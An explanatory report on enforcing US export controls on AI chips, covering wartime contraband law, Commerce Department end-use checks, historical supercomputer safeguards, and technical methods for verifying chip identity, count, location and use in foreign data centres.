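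Iran has other supply routes that American warships can't easily reach. Gulf News' *US military targets IRGC weapons routes through Caspian Sea* (2026) describes military supplies reaching Iran on Russian ships, by land through Central Asia and on Chinese cargo planes. A plane can fly from western China to Iran without crossing the sea, and American fighters are not allowed to intercept it in neutral airspace along the way.

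#### Through a neutral port

Suppose instead that a trader in Port Klang buys the servers from Taiwan and plans to send them on to Iran. Under the doctrine of continuous voyage, the US Navy could capture them between Taiwan and Malaysia, if the doctrine covers conditional contraband.

The ship's papers probably wouldn't reveal the plan. JMIC's *Blockade Enforcement* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Navy told ships passing near Iran to have certain documents ready for review, such as the bill of lading and a signed letter from their agent at the next port. For this voyage, the papers would truthfully show a delivery to a company in Port Klang, so the Navy would need other evidence, such as a payment from Tehran or a record of the trader's earlier shipments.

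The trader's plans also affect whether the servers have an enemy destination. They have one from the start if he already has an Iranian buyer, but not if he is buying stock to sell to anyone in Malaysia, even if an Iranian agent later buys some of it. American forces can't search the servers once they are in Malaysia. Malaysia requires a permit to export American AI chips, and the US government can ask it to refuse one, but the law of neutrality doesn't oblige Malaysia to refuse.

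#### A neutral data centre that the enemy uses remotely

In the third case, a Malaysian company buys the servers for its data centre in Johor and rents them to the Iranian military over the internet. The San Remo Manual and the April notice both require contraband to be destined for enemy territory. The servers' final destination is Johor, so they are not contraband under either definition, even if the Iranian military uses them every day to choose targets.

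The Swedish leather case also involved a neutral company making something for the enemy, but the leather itself went to Germany as boots. The servers are more like the factory's sewing machines, which stayed in Sweden, and the case doesn't support seizing those.

The United States would have a better argument if the Iranian military bought the servers itself and kept them in rented space in Johor. The traditional rules also covered goods on their way to the enemy's government or armed forces, and did not always require delivery to enemy territory. A lawyer could argue that the Iranian military is the recipient wherever it keeps its computers, but no settled rule covers this case.

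Malaysia may not have to stop the rental either. Under another of the 1907 Hague conventions, a neutral state doesn't have to prevent warring states from using telegraph and telephone cables on its territory, including privately owned ones. If it does restrict their use, it must treat both sides equally. Lawyers disagree about how far that rule extends to modern computer networks, and a data centre can produce military analysis as well as carry messages.

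American export rules go further than the law of war in this case. Iran is in Country Group D:5, so the November 2026 limit on data centres covers Iranian customers. These 400 chips are below that limit, but the older headquarters test would apply if an Iranian company rented more than half of the data centre's computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security can enforce both rules by imposing penalties and cutting off future supplies, but the Navy has no right to seize the chips.

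#### Smuggled chips for China

Suppose an American warship stops a neutral ship in the Arabian Sea on good evidence that it is carrying drone parts to Iran. The boarding party finds the parts, along with a crate of smuggled H100s addressed to a company in Shanghai. The warship can seize the drone parts as contraband, but not the H100s, because the United States is not at war with China and the chips are not going to Iran.

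The April notice would blur this distinction, because in it the Navy also claimed a wartime right to search and seize any ship under US Treasury sanctions, wherever it was. If the Treasury sanctioned a Malaysian ship for carrying chips to China, the notice's wording would allow the Navy to stop the ship anywhere outside neutral waters, even if it had never traded with Iran. Just Security finds no established legal doctrine that supports this claim, and notes that no naval warfare manual treats a country's own sanctions as grounds for a wartime search.

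## Who may inspect chips after they arrive?

Once an H100 is running in a data centre in Johor, American officials need Malaysia's consent to inspect it, because a government may not carry out official duties on another state's territory without that state's permission. American export rules still apply to the chip, but they don't give anyone the right to enter the building.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) visits buyers abroad for what it calls end-use checks. It also relies more and more on companies to check each other, which makes a visit unnecessary.

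### How an end-use check works

In a pre-licence check, an officer visits the buyer while the Bureau is considering an application, to find out whether the buyer is a real company that could plausibly use what it has ordered. In a post-shipment verification, an officer asks to see the goods after delivery.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which covers checks related to Russia and Belarus, divides the process into five steps. For servers delivered to a company in Johor, they would go roughly like this:

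1. An analyst at the Bureau picks the shipment from export records, licence files and intelligence reports.
2. The Bureau notifies the Malaysian government, the company or both, and an officer arranges the visit through the American embassy.
3. The officer goes to the data centre, looks for the servers and collects evidence.
4. The analyst recommends a rating, and a supervisor makes the final decision.
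5. If the rating is bad, the analyst puts the company on an internal watch list and takes further action.

A favourable rating means the buyer has the goods and is using them as the licence and the rules allow. An unfavourable rating means the officer found signs of a violation, such as diversion, and it should lead to an investigation. The rating is "unverified" if the officer couldn't complete the check, for example because the company had moved or wouldn't open a locked room. An unverified rating should lead to a nomination for the Unverified List, a public list of companies the Bureau could not check.

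The inspector general found that analysts did the first step largely by hand, searching millions of shipping records, and that most of those interviewed did not know or use the Bureau's own guide to choosing targets. One analyst looked for shipments 12 months old, while another went back as far as five years. A smuggler can resell a server within weeks, so either search could come too late for AI chips.

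### How many checks, and with what results?

The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 were pre-licence checks. The Bureau's export control officers, stationed at American embassies and consulates, carried out about 88% of all the checks.

Only 11 of these officers were abroad as of 2025, according to the findings in a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives. If so, each did an average of about 147 checks in the year, or nearly three a week, often in several countries. The Bureau says it is hiring many more enforcement staff in 2026. Other American officials do some of the remaining checks, and GAO, the congressional audit office, found that trade staff were doing them without guidance.

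The annual report does not include the results of the 1,840 checks. Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025) describes a new law that requires annual reports on the checks to congressional committees, so fuller figures may appear. For now, the best breakdown is for the 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023:

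| Rating | Checks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 544 | 80% |
| Unfavourable | 38 | 6% |
| Unverified | 94 | 14% |

Checks that officers failed to complete outnumbered those that found a violation by more than two to one. These shares don't show how common diversion is, because analysts were looking for suspicious shipments. The State Department runs a similar programme for arms exports. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements* reports that just under a third of the cases the department closed in fiscal year 2025 were unfavourable, but the department may choose riskier cases.

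The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 642 post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong over five fiscal years. American companies made about 9.3 million exports there in that period, or about 14,600 for every check. Those exports include ordinary goods that nobody needs to inspect, so the rate for AI chips could be much higher.

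Of the 642 checks the Bureau chose to make, it also left 99 open for months or years, and officers never carried out 23 of those. In 13 cases with bad results, analysts did not put the Chinese companies on the watch list. Managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, partly because the Bureau's software can't send reminders. The Bureau accepted the auditors' recommendations but disputed the conclusion that its enforcement in China was inadequate, saying that end-use checks are only one part of that enforcement.

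### When the host government refuses

China has often delayed or blocked checks. On 7 October 2022, the day it announced the chip controls, the Bureau adopted a policy that penalises companies whose governments do this. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain that the Bureau can put a company on the Unverified List if the host government's inaction has prevented a check for 60 days after the request. If the government still doesn't cooperate, they add, the Bureau can move the company to the Entity List, the export blacklist, through a further 60-day process.

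Being on the Unverified List is mostly a nuisance. Exporters can't use licence exceptions to ship to a listed company, and they need a written statement from it before shipping goods that don't require a licence. Being on the Entity List is much worse, because it can cut a company off from American technology.

Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Announces New End-Use Check Policy* notes that the penalties apply whether the company or its government is at fault. A company in Shanghai could be willing to show an officer its servers and still be blacklisted. The Bureau's enforcement chief, Matthew Axelrod, justified this by citing the risk of diversion, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 31, Including YMTC, to Unverified List* (2022). If nobody can check the goods, the risk is the same whoever is responsible. The policy also gives companies a reason to lobby their own government.

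The policy seems to have had some effect. When the Bureau announced it, it put 31 Chinese entities, including the memory-chip maker YMTC, on the Unverified List, and it later removed 27 entities after verifying them, according to *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High-Tech Chinese Companies to Entity List*. Checks approved for China and Hong Kong rose from 62 in fiscal year 2022 to 238 in 2023. China also dropped its Covid restrictions during that period, which would have made visits easier anyway.

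The time limits are long for goods as portable as AI chips. A company that had already resold its servers could have 120 days to get them back or find similar ones before it was put on the blacklist.

### Cold War paperwork

During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated their controls on the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) and tracked many goods with two documents. Before a sale, the buyer got an import certificate from its own government, promising to import the goods and not to re-export them without permission. The seller used the certificate to apply for an export licence. After the goods arrived, the buyer's government could issue a delivery verification, which went to the exporting country as evidence of their arrival.

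Under this system, no foreign official had to enter anyone's premises. That made it acceptable to some countries outside CoCom, including neutral Switzerland, which issued its own import certificates.

The paperwork could show that goods had arrived, but not that they stayed. In 1983, for example, West German customs officers seized parts of an American VAX computer on their way to the Soviet Union. The computer had first gone to South Africa, so a certificate of delivery there would have been accurate.

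Malaysia could issue similar certificates for AI chips without letting American officers in, especially if its planned law makes data centres disclose their imports. The certificates would reveal shipments that never arrived, like the one an American official tried to find in Singapore in the California smuggling case. To detect later resales, Malaysia would have to issue new certificates periodically, and someone would have to inspect the chips each time.

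### The Cray in New Delhi

In the mid-1980s India wanted an American supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reported that such a machine could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, while less powerful computers took more than 150. But the computer could also help design nuclear weapons. India had tested a nuclear device in 1974, and the Soviet Union was its main arms supplier.

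The US government wanted Americans to operate the computer and to have the right to make surprise inspections. India rejected both demands as infringements of its sovereignty. In December 1986 the two governments reached a tentative agreement. They kept the details secret, but the US had reportedly dropped both demands.

India wanted the two-processor Cray X-MP/24 but settled in October 1987 for the single-processor X-MP/14, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. In November 1987, a minister assured the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's parliament, that the two models used identical processors. The computer went to the NCMRWF, a weather centre in New Delhi, which dates the computer's dedication to March 1989.

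Accounts of the safeguards differ somewhat. Martin and Raghuram write in *Fray over Cray* that the computer was under direct US security until 1994, which is surprising if India had kept American operators out. Americans may have guarded the machine and controlled access while Indians ran it.

Whatever its exact terms, the arrangement did restrict the computer's use. Auerbach (1993), in *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears*, relays Indian press reports from May 1992 that the centre had turned away scientists who wanted to run calculations for combat aircraft and missiles. The restrictions were easier to enforce because there was only one machine, in a known room. An AI server is much easier to hide than an early supercomputer. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, explains that early supercomputers were hard to acquire or use secretly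 because they were large and rare and needed long-term support from the maker.

A second sale failed. The Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore ordered another Cray for $10 million, but the two governments argued about safeguards for two years, and India withdrew in December 1992. Cray had already built the computer and couldn't find another buyer.

India had meanwhile spent $10 million developing its own supercomputer, the Param, which linked as many as 256 small computers. Auerbach reports that by 1993 the latest model was 28 times as powerful as the undelivered Cray, though far less powerful than the best Crays, and that the Param sold for about $350,000. India could use it for anything, including nuclear research, and sell it to anyone.

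Gary Milhollin, who campaigned against the sale, thought that India's need to build its own machine vindicated American policy. He had a point, because three years later India's main nuclear research centre was planning to buy a Cray for high-speed work. It had computers of its own, but the head of its computer division said they would have to be modified for such work. But the dispute had also helped create a supplier that Washington didn't control. A country that wants AI chips today can't build an equivalent as cheaply, though it may be able to buy Huawei's.

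### A law that required visits

In 1997, reports emerged that American computers had reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and Chinese research centres with possible military links. Johnston says these reports were part of the reason Congress passed the 1998 defence authorisation act that November. The act required the Commerce Department to visit every computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS that companies shipped to about 50 countries, including China, India, Israel and Russia.

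The law left officials no discretion over which computers to visit. Analysts could not choose badly, but officers had to spend time on computers that worried nobody. Ordinary desktops later passed the original threshold of 2,000 MTOPS, so officers would eventually have had to inspect office PCs if the law had not let the threshold rise with the licensing limits.

Congress could order American officials to make the visits, but other governments could refuse to admit them. China resisted such visits until June 1998, when it accepted an arrangement with strict limits. It treated American requests as non-binding and insisted that one of its own ministries carry out the visit, which American officials could attend if invited. It would not allow a first visit more than six months after the computer arrived.

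GAO concluded in 1998 that post-shipment visits helped to detect and deter physical diversion, but confirmed only where a computer was, not how its owner used it. This was a serious limitation because the same computer could forecast the weather or simulate a warhead. The limitation is more serious for AI chips in a data centre, since the user may be in another country.

An alternative to watching the machine in person was to monitor detailed logs of its use. Johnston describes a 1991 proposal by the American and Russian academies of science for US officials to do this with American computers in Russia. Logs can show who used a computer and for how long, but they also reveal much more about the owner's work than a visit does.

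### Checks by companies instead of officials

#### Validated end users

Since 2007 the Bureau has approved some foreign companies as validated end users. Suppliers can send these companies specified goods without applying for a licence each time. In return, the companies open their records and premises to American reviews. The Bureau therefore examines each company thoroughly once instead of examining every shipment. The companies have a strong reason to cooperate because they can lose their status.

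In September 2025, the Bureau revoked the authorisations of validated end users in China. These authorisations had allowed some foreign-owned chip factories to receive equipment without individual licences. The Bureau revoked them because its policy had changed, so good behaviour does not guarantee that a company can keep its status.

The Bureau's 2024 rule, *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, created a version of the scheme for data centres but excluded countries under a US arms embargo. The AI Diffusion Rule then added demanding conditions. Takshashila Institution's *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000* (2025) lists US government cybersecurity standards, physical security modelled on the US military's, and a supply chain independent of China. The Indian think tank doubted that any company could get approval without assurances from its government,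 so the process would still have involved diplomacy.

The November 2026 rule abolished the data-centre version but kept the general scheme, according to National Law Review.

#### The buyer's security procedures

Under the January 2026 policy on sales to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires licence applicants to describe the buyer's physical security and how the buyer screens customers. If the buyer rents out computing power, the applicant must also list any intended remote users from eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran. Such a buyer may not transfer model weights trained on the chips to anyone the applicant didn't disclose, unless the Bureau agrees.

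The Bureau says it will "routinely confirm" relevant parts of these certifications by any method it considers appropriate, but it still needs the Chinese government's consent for a visit in China. The required test by an independent laboratory doesn't need that consent because it takes place in the United States, but it only confirms what the chip can do before export. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) says the policy raises immediate questions about enforceability, and it is hard to see how an American exporter could confirm who logs in to a computer in Shenzhen.

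#### Customer records from data centres

Suppliers must keep records of the customer checks they obtain from data centres under the November 2026 rule. If a sale doesn't need a licence, the supplier must also tell the data centre that it will need the Bureau's permission if it later starts providing restricted computing access.

The Bureau can then examine the records at the supplier's office, which may be in California. It doesn't need Malaysia's permission, and the data centre has to cooperate if it wants more chips. This is a clever way for the Bureau to work around its shortage of officers, but the Malaysian government may see it as an inspection of Malaysian companies without its consent.

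The records also depend on people who have money at stake. A data centre operator that wants chips has a reason to describe a doubtful tenant favourably, and a supplier that wants the sale has a reason to believe that description. The threat of penalties discourages this, but mostly among suppliers that American courts can reach.

### The terms of a visit

An agreement to allow visits leaves their scope open until the two governments settle the details. The table gives a narrow and a wide version of each term for visits to data centres in Johor.

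| Term | Narrow version | Wide version |
|---|---|---|
| Who enters | Malaysian officials, who report to the Americans | American officers and technical experts |
| Notice | 30 days | A few hours |
| How often | Once, within six months of delivery | Several times a year while the chips are in use |
| What they may see | Chips and serial numbers | Customer records and usage logs as well |
| Protection of secrets | Officers take no copies away | Officers can copy records and share them with other agencies |
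| Cost of refusal | The governments discuss it | The company loses its supply of chips |

Who can do the inspection depends partly on what they have to check. An officer who may see only serial numbers doesn't need to know much about AI or the tenants, so Malaysian customs staff could do the job. But an officer who has to find out whether Chinese companies are using more than 12 million TPP needs customer records, and probably someone who can interpret them. The American rule is based partly on who uses the chips, so it requires a more intrusive inspection than a rule based only on where they are.

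Long notice is more harmful if visits are also rare. A dishonest operator with a month's notice could borrow servers for a single visit, but doing so four times a year at a few hours' notice would be expensive. A single visit soon after delivery also can't detect chips that are removed in their second year.

Staffing as well as diplomacy limits the number of visits. Suppose the five countries under the new licence requirement together have 200 data centres with controlled chips. At 147 checks per officer, visiting each one twice a year would take nearly three officers full time, or a quarter of the 11 that the Bureau had abroad.

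Secrecy can also require restrictions on the host's own staff. Tech Monitor reported that when the Hong Kong Observatory bought a Cray supercomputer, American conditions included 24-hour cameras and access for only a handful of cleared officials. A senior forecaster wasn't allowed to use it. Such terms could work for one weather computer but would make a commercial data centre with hundreds of customers almost impossible to run.

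### What the host and the exporter want

A host state can first argue sovereignty, as India did successfully in 1986. Malaysia can add that it never agreed to American policy on China, and that a company renting out computing power in Johor may be obeying every Malaysian law. If American officers can enter at short notice and punish a refusal, they are in effect policing Malaysian territory.

The commercial argument is that tenants may leave a data centre if foreign officials can read its customer files. Those tenants may include banks, hospitals and government agencies whose records have nothing to do with China. American cloud companies compete for the same tenants, and the November rule exempts them from the licence requirement in Malaysia, so a Malaysian operator has some reason to worry about showing its customer list to US officials.

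Malaysia also has to think about precedent. China has export controls too, including on rare earths. If Malaysia lets American officers inspect American chips, it will find it harder to refuse Chinese officers who want to see what a Malaysian factory did with Chinese rare-earth magnets. Malaysia could treat both countries alike by having its own officials lead every visit.

The exporter can answer that visits are a condition of sale, and that a buyer who objects can look for another supplier. This argument is persuasive when the buyer agrees to the condition before paying, but weaker when the exporter adds it after the chips are installed, as the November rule does for some data centres.

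The better argument for wide terms is that narrow ones may produce visits that prove very little. The Bureau has too few officers to make up for weak visits by making many more of them. It can refuse a licence where it can't get adequate access, but governments don't always stick to such refusals. In October 1995, experts from five American agencies rejected the sale of a Cray supercomputer to Israel's Ministry of Defense because the machine was going to a secret site. Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site* reports that officials later approved the sale. A non-aligned government that knows of this case will reasonably suspect that the strictness of inspection terms depends as much on friendship with the United States as on risk.

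A bargain is possible because the terms that help most in finding missing chips differ from those that reveal most about the tenants. Malaysia could accept short notice and repeated visits if its own officials led the inspections and the Americans saw only the hardware. Washington would learn whether the chips were still in Johor, which is what it needs to know about smuggling, but it would still have to rely on suppliers' records to find out who was renting them.

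## What can an inspector establish?

An inspector who gets into a data centre in Johor may want to know which chips are there, how many there are, whether they are where they should be, and what they are doing. Each question needs different evidence. If the operator cooperates, the inspector can answer the first three fairly well with existing methods. Finding out what a chip is doing is much harder, and finding an undeclared data centre is harder still.

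### Which chip is it?

International shipments carry customs codes from the Harmonized System, which nearly all countries use. Code 8542.31 covers processors and controllers, so an H100 shares it with the controller in a microwave oven. A complete server usually falls under heading 8471, as a laptop does. The codes can help an officer decide which crates to open, but the officer can't tell from them whether a chip is controlled. American export filings are more specific because they include the control-list number, such as 3A090, but the exporter chooses that number.

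Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest following a random sample of chips through the licence, invoice, air waybill and warehouse records to see whether the documents match. They consider this method weak on its own because people can forge them.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Customs code | The broad kind of goods | An honest trader |
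| Model name on the label | The model | A genuine label |
| Serial number | The individual chip | A genuine label and the maker's records |
| Cryptographic check | The individual chip | A running chip whose secret key is safe |
| Speed or timing test | The type of chip, or a minimum for its performance | A running chip and permission to run software on it |

An officer who trusts a chip's label can compare it with a list of controlled models, or use it to look up the model's total processing performance (TPP) in a reference table. For known models, a false label therefore defeats a TPP threshold as easily as it defeats a list.

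Labels don't prove that a server is genuine. In the New York case involving Super Micro, prosecutors allege that the defendants sent the real servers to China, then showed inspectors non-working copies with the maker's labels and serial-number stickers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the equipment works, and suggest cryptographic attestation for stronger evidence. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips each contain a secret key, which the chip can use to produce a reply that no other chip could.

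Tee and Happel (2026) say in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with the chip and laboratory equipment might be able to extract the key. They propose identifying a chip by tiny differences from manufacturing. Their program makes parts of the chip race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip. In a test on 24 H200s, they matched a new run to the right chip 98.8% of the time, and 100% of the time when they used the better of two runs. But 24 chips is a small sample, and they have not yet shown that the fingerprint stays the same after the chip is moved, restarts or runs at a different temperature.

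A timing test can also identify the type of chip without relying on its label. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, measured how long each part of a chip took to read different regions of its memory. Three Nvidia chips from different generations, the V100, H200 and B200, produced clearly different patterns. The patterns reflect the chip's design, so the test might not distinguish an H100 from an H800, which uses the same die.

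An inspector can measure a chip's TPP directly, but the result is only a minimum, because real programs don't reach the theoretical peak. If an unknown chip performs 400 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, its TPP is at least 400 × 16 = 6,400, which is over the main threshold of 4,800. A result of 250 trillion, or a TPP of 4,000, doesn't prove that the chip is below the threshold. A speed test also can't measure die area, which the inspector needs for the performance density rule.

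### How many are there?

Suppose an operator declares 1,000 chips by serial number, and 50 of them are missing. An inspector who checks 45 of the serial numbers at random has about a 90% chance of discovering that at least one chip is missing.

Each chip she picks has a 95% chance of being present. The chance that all 45 are present is about 0.95 multiplied by itself 45 times, which is 0.10. In general, if m of N declared chips are missing and she checks n, the probability of finding at least one gap is:

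P ≈ 1 − (1 − m/N)ⁿ

The approximation treats each pick as independent, but the inspector won't check the same chip twice. This helps her slightly, and the exact figure here is 90.6%. The next table uses the exact calculation.

| Share missing | Checks for a 90% chance, 1,000 chips | Checks for a 90% chance, 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 22 |
| 5% | 44 | 45 |
| 1% | 205 | 229 |
| 0.1% | 900 | 2,276 |

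When a large share of the chips is missing, the number an inspector must check hardly depends on the size of the data centre. But that number roughly doubles when the missing share halves, so sampling works well for catching an operator who has sold a twentieth of its chips but poorly for catching one who has sold a handful.

The calculation assumes that the inspector chooses the chips at random, that the operator can't fill the gaps before she looks, and that every check is reliable. If she mistakes a dummy chip for a real one half the time, her chance of finding a problem falls from 90% to about 68%. She also has to pick individual chips instead of whole servers. If six of 125 eight-chip servers are missing and she picks six servers to check all 48 chips in them, she has only a 26% chance of picking a missing server.

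A missing chip doesn't prove smuggling, because chips break and are replaced. Avellar and Grunewald cite an American supercomputing centre that replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 A100s and H100s per year. At that rate, a data centre with 1,000 chips would replace four or five a year, so the inspector also needs its repair records.

The inspector could also check a sample without travelling. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could ask an operator to send particular chips to a nearby American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. They expect little disruption because data centres already replace faulty chips. A few requests would cause little disruption, but 45 would be about ten times the number of chips normally replaced in a year, and would interrupt work on about 38 of the 125 servers. A live video tour would be less disruptive. The inspector could tell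 staff which racks to open and ask them to hold up a code to show that the video is live, though Avellar and Grunewald warn that AI-generated video makes such tours less reliable than visits.

### Where are they?

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond (ms), two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Suppose a server at a known location sends a chip a message and receives the reply 1 ms later. The signal has travelled at most 200 km there and back, so the chip is within 100 km:

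Maximum distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in ms / 2

The chip is usually closer than this, because cables take detours and computers need time to respond.

A reply to Singapore within 1 ms shows that a chip isn't in China. Guangzhou is about 2,600 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 ms. But the chip could be in Singapore, in Johor or on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam. The method is therefore better at showing that a chip isn't in China than that it is still in the licensed building.

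Alpay and Alpay tried the method on rented chips. A machine in Bulgaria contacted 30 measurement points around the world, but the reply from the nearest showed only that the machine was within 3,168 km of it, and the readings were consistent with both Reykjavik and Sofia. For a B200, they measured in the other direction, from 169 devices in a worldwide measurement network to the chip, and discarded one physically impossible reading. The fastest reply took 0.79 ms, which placed the chip within 79 km of the device that received it. Together, the readings placed the chip within 44 km of the data centre where the provider said it was. They could locate a V100, which had fewer devices nearby, only to within 270 km.

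A slow reply gives the Bureau a reason to send an inspector, but it doesn't show that the chip has left the country. The operator may have added a delay or have a poor connection.

The server also has to verify that the right chip replied. It can do this with the secret key if nobody has extracted it. Tee and Happel want to use their chip fingerprint instead, but their test takes about 2.9 seconds. A variation of even 0.1% in the running time would be 2.9 ms, which would add 290 km to the possible distance. They acknowledge that the method is secure only if the timing is consistent.

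Location evidence can also come from satellite navigation, radio tags or internet addresses. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes all of these as easier to fake than signal delay. Signal delay is also cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. But this method works only when a chip is running and connected to a network, so it can't track chips in transit.

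### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's system

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require some form of checking for exported AI chips. It was not law in early December 2026, but its chances were good. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Congressional leaders have since agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

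The March text of the Chip Security Act requires a "chip security mechanism", and Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that periodic on-site audits would count as one. This is looser than the tracking mandate people often describe. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, relaying a House committee's press release, reports that the bill requires location verification. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism and have up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose it. According to ZDNet Korea, the text doesn't force companies to install tracking or remote shut-off, and the Secretary of Commerce could waive some requirements. The department could therefore comply without using signal delay.

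Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" audits don't have to be random or at short notice. This is a serious weakness, because the sampling calculation doesn't hold without those conditions.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chipmakers including Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

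Nvidia's products support Foster's account. In May 2026 the company released Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for data centres. Customers install a small program on their servers, and the program sends data about the chips to a cloud service that Nvidia runs (NVIDIA, 2026). The company's software estimates location partly from network delays, according to *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware).

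At first, customers could choose whether to use Nvidia's monitoring service. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought the service was unlikely to stop smuggling because operators could decline it. In November 2026 Nvidia reportedly began requiring it for cloud companies in South-East Asia that wanted official partner status. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the service.

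TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will also make physical checks after delivery. The company hasn't disclosed any penalties. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement starts or exactly how it will verify locations during government audits. It describes the service's cryptographic check as a feature for Blackwell and newer chips, which would exclude the H100.

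Buyers worry that a maker who can monitor a chip could also spy on its owner or switch it off. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Fleet Intelligence can't disable chips, and Nvidia has published the program's code so customers can see what it sends. But a Malaysian operator still has to give an American company a continuous record of how busy its chips are, which is much more than a signal-delay check alone would reveal.

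### What are they doing?

The operator's own records are the best existing evidence of what chips are doing. Ansari notes that cloud companies already record which chips each customer uses, for how long, and how the chips are connected, because they need this for billing. An inspector could use these records to apply the November 2026 limit on Chinese customers' computing power.

If the inspector doesn't trust the records, she can look for signs of training in measurements such as power use and network traffic. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Suppose a data centre runs 1,000 jobs, of which 20 are training. Software that is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job would flag 19 of the training jobs and 49 of the others, so most of the flagged jobs would not be training. The 95% figure also comes from cooperative settings,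 and nobody has systematically tested such software on operators who try to mislead it.

An inspector can't identify AI training from electricity use alone. Training BLOOM, a large language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or 150 kilowatts on average, but a climate simulation could use as much.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a more thorough method called compute accounting. The operator declares what every chip did, and a verifier reruns some of the declared jobs to check that the results match. The operator then has to show that the chip-hours the verifier can't account for are too few for a prohibited training run. For example, 1,000 H100s provide 720,000 chip-hours in 30 days. If the verifier can account for 690,000, the other 30,000 are about 1% of the chip-hours DeepSeek needed to train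 V3.

But the rerun uses the operator's programs and data, which may be valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart say it would have to happen in a data centre both sides trust, and they admit this is a lot to ask.

They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but only a slow link to the outside, which could send text to users but would be too slow for the group to take part efficiently in a larger training run. Inspectors would need physical access to the equipment but not access to the customers' code.

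Chips could also count their own operations. The H100 already has counters, but Ansari considers them easy to tamper with because engineers designed them to find faults. He cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four to become widespread.

### Data centres that nobody has declared

Sampling and signal delay reveal nothing about a site that isn't on the inspector's list. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had this problem in Iraq in the 1980s, when its inspections of declared sites failed to detect a secret nuclear weapons programme.

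In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts (MW), enough to power some 10,000 H100s. The main clue is the cooling equipment.

| H100s | Power | What is visible from outside | Detection by satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant, unusual for a building of this size | Reliable if nobody is hiding the site |
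| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | Much harder |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning; the site fits in a 12-metre container | Not feasible |

The 10 MW figure comes from one study, in which image-recognition software found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed the four smaller ones. Four is too few to show where detection stops working, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. But the figure applies only if nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s can't be ruled out.

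Satellites are of little use for enforcing the American limit on data centres, because about 758 H100s are enough to reach it and they use less than 1 MW. Electricity records don't solve the problem either, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as a site with 100 H100s.

Public evidence covers only part of the world's chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by the research group Epoch AI, which identified large facilities containing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. A determined search could find more, because Epoch AI looked only for the largest sites. It also traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them, but knowing who owns the chips doesn't establish where they are.

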